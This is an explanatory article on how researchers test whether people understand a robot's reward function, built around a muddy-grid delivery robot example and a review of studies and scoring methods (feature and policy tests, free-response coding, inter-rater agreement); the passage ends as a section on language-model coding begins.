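# Measuring whether people understand a robot's reward function

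## What understanding a reward function means

A reward function assigns a number to what a robot does, and a robot that plans with one searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Engineers write some reward functions by hand, and robots infer others from people who demonstrate a task or pick the better of two attempts. In both cases, the reward function determines how the robot makes trade-offs, such as between speed and safety, and people who teach the robot, supervise it or work beside it have good reason to want to know those trade-offs. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a passenger in a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly to make a right turn. The car suddenly brakes to merge behind another car. Passengers who know that the car puts safety well above efficiency will expect this, while others may be frightened.

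That knowledge is harder to define, because a person can have one part of it and lack another, as a toy example can show.

### A delivery robot on a muddy grid

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a grid of squares, one square at a time, and some of the squares are muddy. Its reward function is:

reward = 20 × delivery − 3 × mud squares crossed − 1 × steps taken

Delivery, mud and steps are the *features*, the measurable aspects of the situation that the reward function counts. The numbers in front of them are the *weights*. A "mud weight of 3" means three points lost per muddy square. The reward is *linear* because it is the sum of each feature times its weight. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) limits its proposals for testing people's knowledge to linear rewards, and most related research also uses linear rewards.

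One particular route is a *trajectory*. The robot's *policy* is the more general rule that says what it does in every situation, including squares it would never reach on its usual round. Three routes lead to the destination:

| Route | Steps | Mud squares | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through mud | 6 | 1 | 20 − 3 − 6 = 11 |
| Short dry detour | 8 | 0 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Long dry detour | 10 | 0 | 20 − 10 = 10 |

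When all three routes are open, the robot takes the eight-step route. If a fence blocks that route, it goes through the mud, because a reward of 11 is higher than 10. It will therefore walk two extra steps to avoid the mud, but not four.

*Regret* is the reward of the best trajectory minus the reward of the one a person gave. Someone who draws the muddy route on the open map has a regret of 12 − 11 = 1. With the fence up, the muddy route has a regret of 0 and the ten-step route has a regret of 1.

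### Predicting the route and knowing the weights

If the mud weight is an unknown *w*, the muddy route scores 14 − *w*. The eight-step route beats the muddy route when *w* is more than 2, and the muddy route beats the ten-step route when *w* is less than 4. Any mud weight between 2 and 4 therefore gives the same choices on both maps. The choices constrain the delivery weight even less. If the robot could also stay at home and score 0, any delivery weight above 9 would send it out along the same routes. Doubling all three weights also leaves the choices unchanged.

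A person who has watched the robot for a week may have noticed that it goes round mud when the detour adds two steps and through it when the detour adds four. That person can predict both choices without knowing any reward values. Huang and colleagues would count this as understanding, because they require only a qualitative grasp of the trade-offs. People need not be able to write down the equation, or even assign the right reward to a piece of behaviour.

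A person can have the wrong weight for mud and still predict the robot's route correctly until the map changes. Suppose the robot gets 20 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point per step and 2 per muddy square. On a new map, the direct route takes 9 steps and crosses three muddy squares, while the only dry route takes 14 steps. The direct route scores 20 − 9 − 6 = 5 and the dry route scores 20 − 14 = 6, so the robot takes the dry route. A person who had settled on a mud weight of 1.5, and had predicted everything correctly so far, would give the direct route 6.5 and wrongly predict that the robot takes it.

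Conversely, people may understand every feature and weight in a reward function and still be unable to turn them into a plan. Sanneman and Shah list this among the drawbacks of simply showing people the reward function. Comparing three routes is easy, but on an open grid, a destination ten squares across and ten up has 184,756 shortest routes, not counting detours.

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, showed how people make planning mistakes even when they can see the payoffs. Their participants used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen, choosing sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as they could. The screen displayed the gains and losses available from each box. Participants found the best sequence less often as the sequences got longer, and less often when it included a large loss. In one version, a bigger gain followed the loss. People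 accepted the loss in a three-move problem, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. Huys and colleagues concluded that people stop evaluating a sequence once they meet a large loss. A model that included this behaviour, plus a learned tendency to approach or avoid particular boxes, matched 91% of the choices.

These participants were playing for their own earnings, so the experiment shows only how people work out what to do from known rewards. It doesn't show how they reason about a robot. Still, someone could make the same mistake on the grid with the fence up, immediately rejecting the muddy route and sending the robot the long way round even though they know the penalty for mud is only 3.

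*Feature understanding* is knowing which features count and how their weights compare. *Policy understanding* is knowing what behaviour the reward function leads to. Two of the four tests that Sanneman and Shah proposed measure feature understanding, and the other two measure policy understanding. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) later found a similar split in a statistical analysis of people's results.

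Understanding a robot's reward function and predicting its actions probably help each other. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), learners who reasoned about the robot's reward appeared to predict its actions better than learners who relied on examples they had already seen. One learner who relied on examples wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously." This pattern was observed in people's explanations, and it may only mean that better learners tend to reason about the reward.

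### What behaviour leaves open

Watching more of the robot's behaviour might not have corrected the person who settled on 2.5. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that behaviour generally determines a reward function only in part, even with unlimited data, a limit called *partial identifiability*. For a given source of evidence, such as the best behaviour in a particular environment, they sort all possible reward functions into groups whose members would produce identical evidence. That evidence can distinguish between groups but never between members of the same group. On the two original maps, mud weights of 2.1, 3 and 3.9 all belong to the same group.

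Reward functions in the same group can look very different. Suppose the delivery robot also gains a point for each step toward the destination and loses a point for each step away from it. The direct route gains 6 points, the eight-step route gains 7 − 1 = 6, and the ten-step route gains 8 − 2 = 6. The totals become 17, 18 and 16, so the ranking doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same for any other set of routes that share a start and reach the destination. A person who believes the robot earns these points for progress is wrong about the features but will still predict its routes correctly.

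This is a case of *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Here Φ is a function of the state that equals zero at the end, and γ discounts later rewards. In the example, Φ is minus the distance to the destination and γ is 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the result that, for one standard model of an agent that chooses with some randomness, shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left once the environment and the discount are known. More remains ambiguous if the robot always takes the best route, because it behaves identically whether it prefers the dry route by one point or by ten. When choices are partly random, mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward widens, so their frequency gives information about the size of the gap.

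Some situations reveal almost nothing about a robot's reward function. Huang and colleagues point out that a car alone on a highway drives at the speed limit and stays in its lane no matter how it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars. Similarly, a delivery robot's route across a map with no mud doesn't show how the robot weighs mud.

As Skalse and colleagues stress, this ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same outcome in the use at hand. But reward functions grouped together in one environment can be separated in another, as the map with three muddy squares separates 2.5 from 3. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if rewards may depend on where each step ends up, and the effects of actions change between learning and use, then in the worst case the evidence leaves the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the change occurs.

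Someone who has seen only the robot's routes on the two original maps can infer that the mud weight is between 2 and 4, but not its exact value. An examiner who marks 2.5 as an error therefore penalizes that person for not knowing something the routes did not show.

### Who needs which kind

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what a person has to do. Skalse (2025) argues in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong account of an agent's reasons may be good enough for copying its behaviour, but not for learning its preferences.

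A co-worker who shares a yard with the delivery robot is closer to the copying case. This person mostly needs policy understanding, and only for that yard, such as whether the robot will go around by the fence or straight through the puddle. A supervisor who must decide whether to send the robot to a different yard also needs feature understanding, because a good record of predictions on the old maps is a poor guide to a map with three puddles in a row. The supervisor also has to judge whether 3 is a reasonable penalty for mud. Sanneman and Shah point out more generally that people in different roles need different information about a robot, and Sanneman's thesis offers a framework for working out what a given user needs.

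Teaching is the most demanding role, at least when the robot is still inferring what its teacher wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this *value alignment setting* as a game. The human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities as the human acts. The paper proves that the pair can act optimally using only the current state of the world and these probabilities. It also proves that doing the task expertly, as if alone, is not always the best way to teach it.

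One of their examples shows why. A human makes two items in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49, so if she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that starts with no view about which she prefers, and reads this as expert behaviour, infers a clear preference for paperclips and makes 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less to her than two paperclips, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

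To choose her actions well, a person teaching a robot has to know what it will conclude from them, but she can't observe its beliefs directly. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, assumed that the human can compute the robot's belief or infer it from behaviour. In their simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, a human and a robot that took account of each other in this way cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human ignored the robot's inferences. The humans were simulated too, so the figures show how much tracking the robot's belief helps someone who can do it. Sanneman and Shah suspect that real people often can't, given the limits of human cognition, so they want robots to explain what they have learned so far.

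Recent experiments with people give that idea some support. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person is busy keeping the cup upright and passes at varying distances from a laptop, so the robot cannot tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person wasn't paying attention to it. In their study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after the robot named the features it was unsure about than after receiving no guidance or only watching the robot move.

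A teacher's understanding of the robot can also go out of date. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, call this teacher-model drift, and it leads teachers to give lessons on things the robot has already learned. They had 101 people take turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they could not see. When the robot opened each of a person's rounds with a statement chosen to correct that person's understanding of it, the robot ended up closer to the true reward than with no statements, though the effect was small (0.30 on a standardised scale). The corrective statements also worked better on this measure than plain summaries of the robot's belief (0.24), but not on the improvement that came from participants' own rounds.

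### The reverse question

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. Tests of reward understanding measure that gap. They judge a person's answers against the robot's reward function, the *ground truth*, even if that function is misguided. In value alignment, this is easy to confuse with testing whether the robot has learned the person's reward, where the person supplies the standard.

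A person can understand a robot's reward function even when the robot has learned the wrong one. Suppose a yard manager wants the robot to give mud a penalty of 10, because the parcels get filthy, but knows that it uses a penalty of 3. The manager understands the robot perfectly, although it has learned badly. Another manager may have taught the robot exactly the right penalty, still think that it ignores mud, and spend the afternoon teaching it again.

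Measures for the reverse question, how well a robot has learned a user's reward function, divide in a similar way. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, compared measures of how close the learned weights are to the user's with measures of how much reward the resulting behaviour earns. In one of their examples, the user gives a short path and a smooth one weights of 0.5 each. One estimate has weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and the other has 0.6 and 0.4, so they are equally close to the user's weights. On one navigation problem, the first estimate produced a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. With the goal in a different place, the first produced a regret of 0.17 and the second produced none.

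## Why there is no standard test

Before 2021, researchers usually wrote a new test each time they wanted to know whether an explanation had helped people understand a robot. Sanneman and Shah surveyed several of these studies before proposing their own tests. The results of four of them have little in common, because the studies used different questions and tested people's understanding of different things.

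### Four studies and their measures

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) had 27 people play the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. The robot planned its route on an up-to-date map of a disaster site, while the commander's map might be missing fallen rubble or newly opened paths. The commander could ask for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to the map, and then had to say whether the route was the best possible or merely adequate. Afterwards, the commanders rated the explanations and their trust in the robot on five-point scales.

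Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. But a question with two possible answers has a *chance level* of 50%, the average score from guessing. The scoring also rewarded guessing. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20 and a pass scored zero, so tossing a coin earned 15 points on average. To deter this, the researchers threatened a 400-point penalty for approving a route the robot couldn't carry out, although the game contained no such routes. The bigger limitation here is that the commander and the robot disagreed only about the map, never about what makes a route good.

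In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019), 26 participants filled a board with coloured blocks alongside a robot arm, under rules similar to Sudoku. The robot treated the rules as a reward function and inferred from each player's moves which parts the player was missing. It warned players who were about to make the board unsolvable, and for one group it also explained which rule the move would break. Players then rated the robot's helpfulness, sociability and intelligence on seven-point scales.

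The players had solved short puzzles on the rules before the game, but nobody tested their knowledge afterwards. The outcomes of the games can't replace such a test. Eight games ended in failure when the robot gave warnings without explanations, compared with two when it explained them. But players in the first group said they hadn't trusted the warnings, so they may have known the rules as well as the second group and ignored the robot.

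*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) measured how well people and a robot worked together in a simulation. The robot scouted buildings and declared each one safe or dangerous. Its human teammate then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took time but prevented fatal injury. The researchers counted successful missions and correct decisions for 202 people, who also rated their own understanding of the robot.

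One version of the robot was never wrong, so a teammate could make every decision correctly just by obeying it. Another version had a faulty camera. When that robot stated how confident it was, its teammates' correct decisions rose from 71.9% to 91.9%, and their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.66 to 5.51 out of 7. But a confidence figure doesn't explain how the robot reaches its decisions, so Wang and colleagues found the higher ratings concerning. The robot's reward function weighed its teammate's health against lost time, but the researchers didn't measure whether people knew how it weighed them.

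Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested people without using a robot in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. People read if-then rules about which meals or medicines would suit an alien, and answered three kinds of question. In simulation questions, they chose a recommendation that followed the rules. In verification questions, they judged whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules. In counterfactual questions, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules.

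The kind of question greatly affected how accurately people answered, even though the same people answered all three kinds and the rules had parallel structures. In the experiments that varied the length of the rules, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question in the medicine version, and under a fifth in the meal version. The rules also stayed on the screen, so the questions tested whether people could use an explanation in front of them, not whether they had learned from it. Each question also introduced a new alien to discourage people from generalising, but someone who understands a reward function should be able to apply it to new situations.

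| Study | People analysed | What they had to understand | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 27 | How the robot's map differed from theirs | Telling the best routes from adequate ones; ratings of explanations and trust |
| Tabrez and colleagues | 26 | The rules of a shared game | Ratings of helpfulness, sociability and intelligence |
| Wang and colleagues | 202 | When to rely on the robot's verdict | Mission success; correct decisions; self-rated understanding |
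| Lage and colleagues | 367 | Written if-then rules | Accuracy and speed on three kinds of question; ratings of difficulty |

Scores from one row can't be converted into scores from another. A person can also score well in any row while knowing very little about a reward function. Imagine a worker who trusts the delivery robot completely and has no idea of its weights. When he sees the eight-step route on the open map, he correctly says it is the best one. He rates the robot as helpful and intelligent. He follows its advice, and the parcels arrive. With the formula on a sheet of paper, he can work out which route scores highest, but without the sheet he may not be able to say whether mud lowers the score more than a step does.

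Two other studies from 2019 came closer to testing knowledge of a reward function. Anderson and colleagues asked people to describe how a game-playing agent made decisions, and Huang and colleagues asked people to identify a robot's best trajectory.

### The 2021 proposal

Sanneman and Shah argued that nobody had a comprehensive way to assess what people know about a reward function, so researchers should use several tests and compare the results. They proposed four:

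- In a *free response test*, people describe in their own words what the robot cares about and how much.
- In a *feature selection test*, they pick the relevant features from a list and give them weights.
- In a *preference test*, they say which of several trajectories the robot's reward function rates highest.
- In a *demonstration test*, they produce the trajectory they think is best under that reward function.

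The free response and feature selection tests measure feature understanding, and the preference and demonstration tests measure policy understanding.

Sanneman and Shah's immediate purpose was to compare *reward explanations*, meaning anything a person sees or hears that conveys the reward function. They planned to try six kinds, including the full list of weights and examples of the robot's best and worst behaviour. The settings would range from a simple grid to a navigation task that people performed while monitoring a second robot. They expected explanations based on features to work better in simple settings and explanations based on behaviour to work better in complex ones. The 2021 paper describes the planned experiment but reports no data, so it can't show that the four tests work.

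A single test would be a poor choice because it could determine which explanation scores higher. Suppose one group reads a table of a delivery robot's reward weights while another watches the robot choose routes. If the test asks for the weights, the first group only has to remember the table. If it asks for a route, the second group has already seen the kind of answer it needs.

A test can also make some explanations unusable. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) gives the example of asking people to predict an agent's next action. The explanation then can't mention that action without giving away the answer, even if mentioning it would be most useful.

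### What four tests cost

Using four tests helps catch what any one of them would miss. Someone who can predict the delivery robot's routes without knowing its weights might pass a preference test but fail a feature selection test, so the result of either test alone would be misleading.

Using several tests takes up more of participants' time, and long sessions can lose more people from some groups than from others. Wang and colleagues designed their study to last 90 minutes and excluded 18 of their 220 participants because of incomplete entries. All 18 were in groups that received explanations. One test can also affect answers to the next, because participants may mention features they saw listed in the earlier test.

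More scores also give researchers more chances to get a false positive and report only that result. If an explanation has no effect and each of four independent scores has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Scores from the same people are usually correlated, which would typically lower this figure. But the 2021 proposal also adds three composite scores, which give researchers more results to choose from: one for the two feature tests, one for the two behaviour tests and one for all four. Researchers can limit the problem by naming their main score in advance.

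Another weakness of the overall composite is that it adds the four scores, each out of 1, with equal weight. A person who totals 1.8 on the feature tests and 0.9 on the behaviour tests receives the same 2.7 as a person with the reverse, although the first knows more about what the robot values and the second knows more about what it will do. The tests also have different baselines. Guessing between two trajectories earns 0.5 on average, while writing nothing in the free response test earns 0.

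The hardest problem is deciding what to believe when the tests disagree. Sanneman and Shah proposed comparing the results but gave no rule for resolving conflicts. A gap between the feature tests and the behaviour tests may reflect a real difference in understanding, since people can have one kind without the other. It is harder to interpret the results when someone explains in their own words that the robot avoids mud but doesn't tick mud on a list. They may have misread the list, or the researcher may have misread their description.

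There is a strong case for using several tests to compare explanations, because any single test might favour one of them. The case is weaker when checking whether a particular person is ready for a particular job. For example, a co-worker who only needs to stay out of the robot's way can skip questions about the reward function's weights.

### A method from situation awareness research

Researchers who study situation awareness have faced a similar problem, and they have a well-established test. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley developed the test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), for pilots in flight simulators. The experimenter pauses the simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks about the current situation, such as where the nearest aircraft is, then checks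 the answers against the simulator's record. Over several decades, researchers have examined whether the pauses disrupt performance and whether the scores reflect real differences in awareness.

Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that Sanneman and Shah had already suggested using SAGAT to evaluate explainable AI. SAGAT involves asking people questions at various points in an interaction to see whether they have the information they need. Why not also use it to test whether people understand a reward function?

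Part of the difficulty is that SAGAT questions are mostly about the current situation, while a reward function is a rule that also covers situations that haven't come up. "How many muddy squares are ahead of the robot?" is a natural SAGAT question with one correct answer, which a person could have seen on the map. "How many points does the robot lose for each muddy square?" also has one correct answer, but someone who has only watched the robot's routes may have no way to find it.

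Pausing a session to test people is also less useful when the reward function stays fixed. A pilot's knowledge of nearby aircraft goes out of date within moments, so it makes sense to test it mid-flight. The delivery robot's mud weight, however, stays the same throughout its round. Different parts of the reward function matter at different times, and a case that would show whether someone understands the mud weight, such as a direct route with three muddy squares, may never arise during the session, so the researcher has to construct it.

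SAGAT includes questions about what will happen next, which come close to testing policy understanding. Some of its practices are also worth borrowing, such as hiding the answer before asking the question and choosing questions based on what the person's job requires. But someone would still have to work out which questions test knowledge of a reward function, and show that the answers reflect that knowledge.

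### No agreed protocol by late 2026

As of December 2026, the field has no agreed protocol for testing whether people understand a robot's reward function. The evidence is partly indirect, since most reviews cover explainable AI or value alignment more broadly, but all of it supports this conclusion.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, analysed 172 papers from a literature search that ran to November 2023. They found that most evaluations used simulations or theoretical proofs, and that researchers usually invented their own scenarios or reused ones from their earlier work. They found no shared scenarios for comparing methods. Only two studies had people explore parts of a system or interact with it to assess alignment, one of them by Sanneman and Shah.

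McKinlay and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of shared scenarios: researchers disagree about what value alignment means, and it is hard to write a scenario that is simple enough to repeat but doesn't have one obviously correct answer. The second reason should be less of an obstacle to testing reward understanding, because the robot's reward function supplies the correct answer. A standard test ought therefore to be easier to build than one for value alignment as a whole. The first reason still applies, since "understanding" can mean knowing the reward function's weights or predicting the robot's behaviour.

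Gyevnar and Towers come closest to addressing the problem in Sanneman and Shah's 2021 paper. They want researchers to test what people can do with an explanation instead of relying on how people rate it. One of their suggestions is to train several agents on different reward functions and ask people to pick an agent's goal from a list. This would test knowledge of a reward function fairly directly, but researchers would have to design and train all those agents, and people might pick the right goal without knowing the weights. Gyevnar and Towers also say that without standard benchmarks, studies can't be compared even when they use objective measures. They describe their paper as the first to collect and compare such measures for explainable reinforcement learning. Its reference list doesn't include Sanneman and Shah's proposal, which evidently had not become a common point of reference after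 four years.

Reviews of explainable AI and robots report similar gaps. Wachowiak and colleagues found that the variety of trust questionnaires makes it harder to compare studies, and that existing questionnaires often fit new experiments poorly. Sobrin-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellan-Olivera (2025), in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, identified a need for a robust way to assess explanation methods. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) found a lack of validation, standardisation and documentation, and noted that user studies often do not evaluate the explanations themselves. Förster, Andriella and Bagchi, in *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?*, reported that there is also no standard for reporting experiments, and developed a web form to address this.

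Studies from 2026 still use different measures. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) asked people to rate six statements on a seven-point scale, including one about whether they could tell what had changed in the robot's motion after their input. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) used five-point ratings, with 14 items on trust and seven on the quality of the explanations. *HiBRIDGE* (2026), which concerns a robot that takes part in group conversations, tested people's predictions. Participants watched clips that stopped just before the robot intervened and predicted its decision, with an explanation in one task and without one in another. This tests policy understanding, but it is built around that robot's decisions about whom to address and what kind of remark to make, so its scores can't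 be compared with those from a robot choosing a route.

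## Free response tests

In a free response test, a researcher might ask a person, "What does this robot try to achieve or avoid, and which of those things matter most to it?" The person writes a few sentences without seeing a list of features. Sanneman and Shah proposed sorting, or *coding*, the content of each answer into a set of features and a set of *pairwise rankings*, each of which ranks one feature as more important than another.

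### From an answer to a score

The score is the *intersection over union* of the answer and the ground truth:

score = items in both the answer and the truth ÷ items in either one

The delivery robot's reward function has six items. Three are features (delivery, mud and steps) and three are rankings (delivery over mud, delivery over steps, and mud over steps). Suppose someone writes, "It wants to deliver the package and takes the shortest way." A coder finds delivery, steps, and delivery over steps. All three are correct and the answer adds nothing false, so it scores 3/6 = 0.50. Other answers would score as follows:

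| Answer | Shared items | Items in either | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wants to deliver the package and takes the shortest way." | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| "It minds mud more than extra steps." | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| "It cares about delivery, mud and steps." | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| "Delivery comes first, then a short route, then avoiding mud." | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| "Delivery comes first, then avoiding people, then a short route." | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |

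The first three people know quite different things. The first would send the robot straight through the mud on the open map, while the second at least knows of a reason to go around it. The last person invented a feature, which led to three errors because the coder also counted two false rankings that involve people.

Someone with a perfect score can still make mistakes, because rankings don't show how far apart the weights are. A person who thinks the mud weight is 1.5 still ranks delivery over mud and mud over steps, so they can score 6/6. But they would give the muddy route 12.5 points and the dry one 12, and predict the wrong route.

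Scores for different robots aren't comparable either. A person who names every feature and ranks none scores 0.50 for the delivery robot but 0.18 (10/55) for a robot with ten features, because ten features produce 45 pairwise rankings.

### Checking the coders

The first answer in the table doesn't state that delivery matters more than a short route. The coder inferred it from "wants". A stricter coder would not count the ranking and would score the answer 2/6, or 0.33. For this reason, two people usually code a sample of the answers separately and compare results before one of them codes the rest.

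How well two coders seem to agree depends heavily on the measure. Suppose they read 100 answers and each finds a mention of mud in 10, but only 5 of those answers are the same. They agree on 5 mentions and 85 absences, which is 90% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement expected by chance, here 82%, and divides by the largest possible improvement over chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Intersection over union, which researchers call the *Jaccard index* when they compare coders, ignores the 85 answers in which neither coder found mud and gives 5/15 = 0.33.

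Kappa can also be misleadingly high. *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* (Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to show that kappa rises when researchers test agreement repeatedly or add a category for missing data. If 50 more people leave their answers blank and the two coders mark them all "blank", their kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.87, though they are no better at recognizing when an answer mentions mud.

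Readers often can't check how free responses were coded. Conry-Murray and colleagues reviewed 956 articles in four psychology journals and found 200 in which people had coded open-ended data. Only 72 of those came with a coding manual, and only 46 of the manuals had enough detail.

### Descriptions and predictions in a strategy game

The fullest example of scored descriptions predates the 2021 proposal. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people at Oregon State University, none of them computer science majors. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is the longer journal version. Participants watched a trained agent play a simple strategy game in which its tank had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging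 friends.

One group saw *saliency maps*, which brightened the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. Another saw *reward bars*, which split the score the agent expected from each action into types, such as damage to enemy forts. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's target and wrote down why before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they answered a free response question: "Please describe the steps in the agent's approach or method."

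Six researchers, two of whom had designed the agent, marked revealing passages in the answers, and two of the six refined the results into 18 codes. Two researchers then separately coded 20% of the answers, about 25, and reached 90.2% agreement. One of them coded the rest. The shared sample was too small to show much about agreement on the rarer codes, one of which applied to only eight people in the whole study.

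Four basic ideas were worth 25 points each:

- The agent acts consistently.
- It tries to maximise its score.
- It attacks enemies and spares friends.
- It prefers large, healthy targets (12.5 points for each half).

Subtler observations earned 5 or 10 extra points. Most misconceptions lost 5 points, but attributing the wrong objective to the agent, such as attacking whatever was nearest, lost 15. Anderson and colleagues tried other values for the extras and deductions and found that the comparison between groups barely changed. But the total is a broader measure than Sanneman and Shah's, because it counts consistency, which isn't a feature of a reward function, and a preference for large targets, which describes what the agent does as much as what it values.

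People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). With the groups pooled, people who saw reward bars also scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). People who saw saliency maps scored higher than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

Prediction accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, with no sign that people improved, and each of the four groups did best at several decisions. At the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. At two others, no group beat the 25% expected from guessing. Reward bars seemed to help when an enemy tank was on the map. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, and people who had seen the bars were more likely to expect that.

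A correct prediction could rest on a poor rule, so I doubt the data show that the group without explanations understood the agent but couldn't put that understanding into words.

A participant who received no explanations got the sixth decision right by reasoning that the target had the lowest health of all the enemies. As a general description, that rule would have lost the participant 5 points, while the opposite rule would have earned 12.5.

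### What only free answers can show

Participants in Anderson and colleagues' study attributed objectives to the agent that it didn't have. Some wrote that it attacked the closest enemy, and others that it tried to keep its own tank alive. Some thought it was responding to threats from forts that could do no harm. A researcher who writes a list of features in advance may not think to include these objectives, and a list that includes them may suggest them to participants.

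The reasons people gave for their predictions were similarly useful. At the fourth decision, 77% of people predicted wrongly, and many expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening a friendly city. One person explained a similar choice with "before attacking you need to save your territory first." Researchers couldn't tell from the wrong click alone that this person assumed the agent shared their priorities.

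Free response tests can also show what people fail to notice. The agent had sometimes attacked its friends at random during training, and it still predicted penalties for this when it was attacking enemies. Only eight participants noticed, and all eight had seen reward bars. Half of all participants saw the bars, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the question had mentioned the predicted penalties, the answers could not have shown who would notice them unaided.

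### Silence, style and vague words

Only 46 of the 124 people wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, although the score was on the screen throughout. The other 78 people's answers missed out on 25 points. Some of these people may not have realised that the agent was maximising its score, and others may have thought it too obvious to mention. Similarly, a co-worker asked about the delivery robot might talk only about mud, because it is obvious that the robot delivers parcels.

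Researchers can reduce this problem by telling people to include the obvious, then asking "Anything else?" and "Which of those matters more?" about the features they have named. These follow-ups don't reveal new features, but they require an interviewer or a survey that adapts to each answer. People may also feel pushed to rank features they have no opinion about, so researchers should accept "I don't know" as an answer.

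Researchers need to decide how to handle blank answers before they collect data, because open questions take more effort than ticking boxes and more people skip them. If the people who know least are the most likely to skip, dropping blank answers makes an explanation look better than it is. Scoring them as zero, however, counts participants who were just tired as not understanding. Reporting the result both ways takes little extra work.

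People who write easily, or who already have the vocabulary, may score higher without understanding more. In the group without explanations, experience with strategy games correlated at 0.44 with description scores but only 0.09 with prediction scores, possibly because players knew how to talk about such an agent. However, 84% of the group were experienced players, so the correlation depends on about five people who weren't. Explanations can also supply vocabulary. Of the 46 people who mentioned maximising the score, 36 had seen reward bars, which displayed expected scores at every decision.

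A practice question about another robot would show participants what a full answer looks like, but would take each of them a few minutes. Conry-Murray and colleagues note that the size of the answer box and the clarity of the instructions also affect the quality of written answers, so both should be the same for every group. Coders shouldn't know which group an answer came from, but an answer that mentions "the bars" may reveal it.

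Other answers are too vague to code with confidence. When participants called something the "biggest threat", Anderson and colleagues couldn't tell whether they meant the unit with the most health or firepower, or were going on a gut feeling. "It's careful" would be similarly unclear for the delivery robot, which could be careful about mud, people or the parcel. A coding manual can help coders interpret such phrases consistently, but their interpretation may still be wrong. It is better to ask participants what they meant, if they are still available. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people select the information they used and then describe it, but this gives up some of the freedom that makes the test worthwhile.

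Someone who can predict the robot's route but can't explain how they do it may write "it just goes the sensible way" and score zero on a free response test. Better questions won't help this person, and only asking them to predict the robot's behaviour will show what they know.

### Coding with language models

Coding responses takes skilled people a lot of time, and researchers have begun to use language models for it. In the studies below, the models coded text other than descriptions of reward functions, and the results vary considerably.

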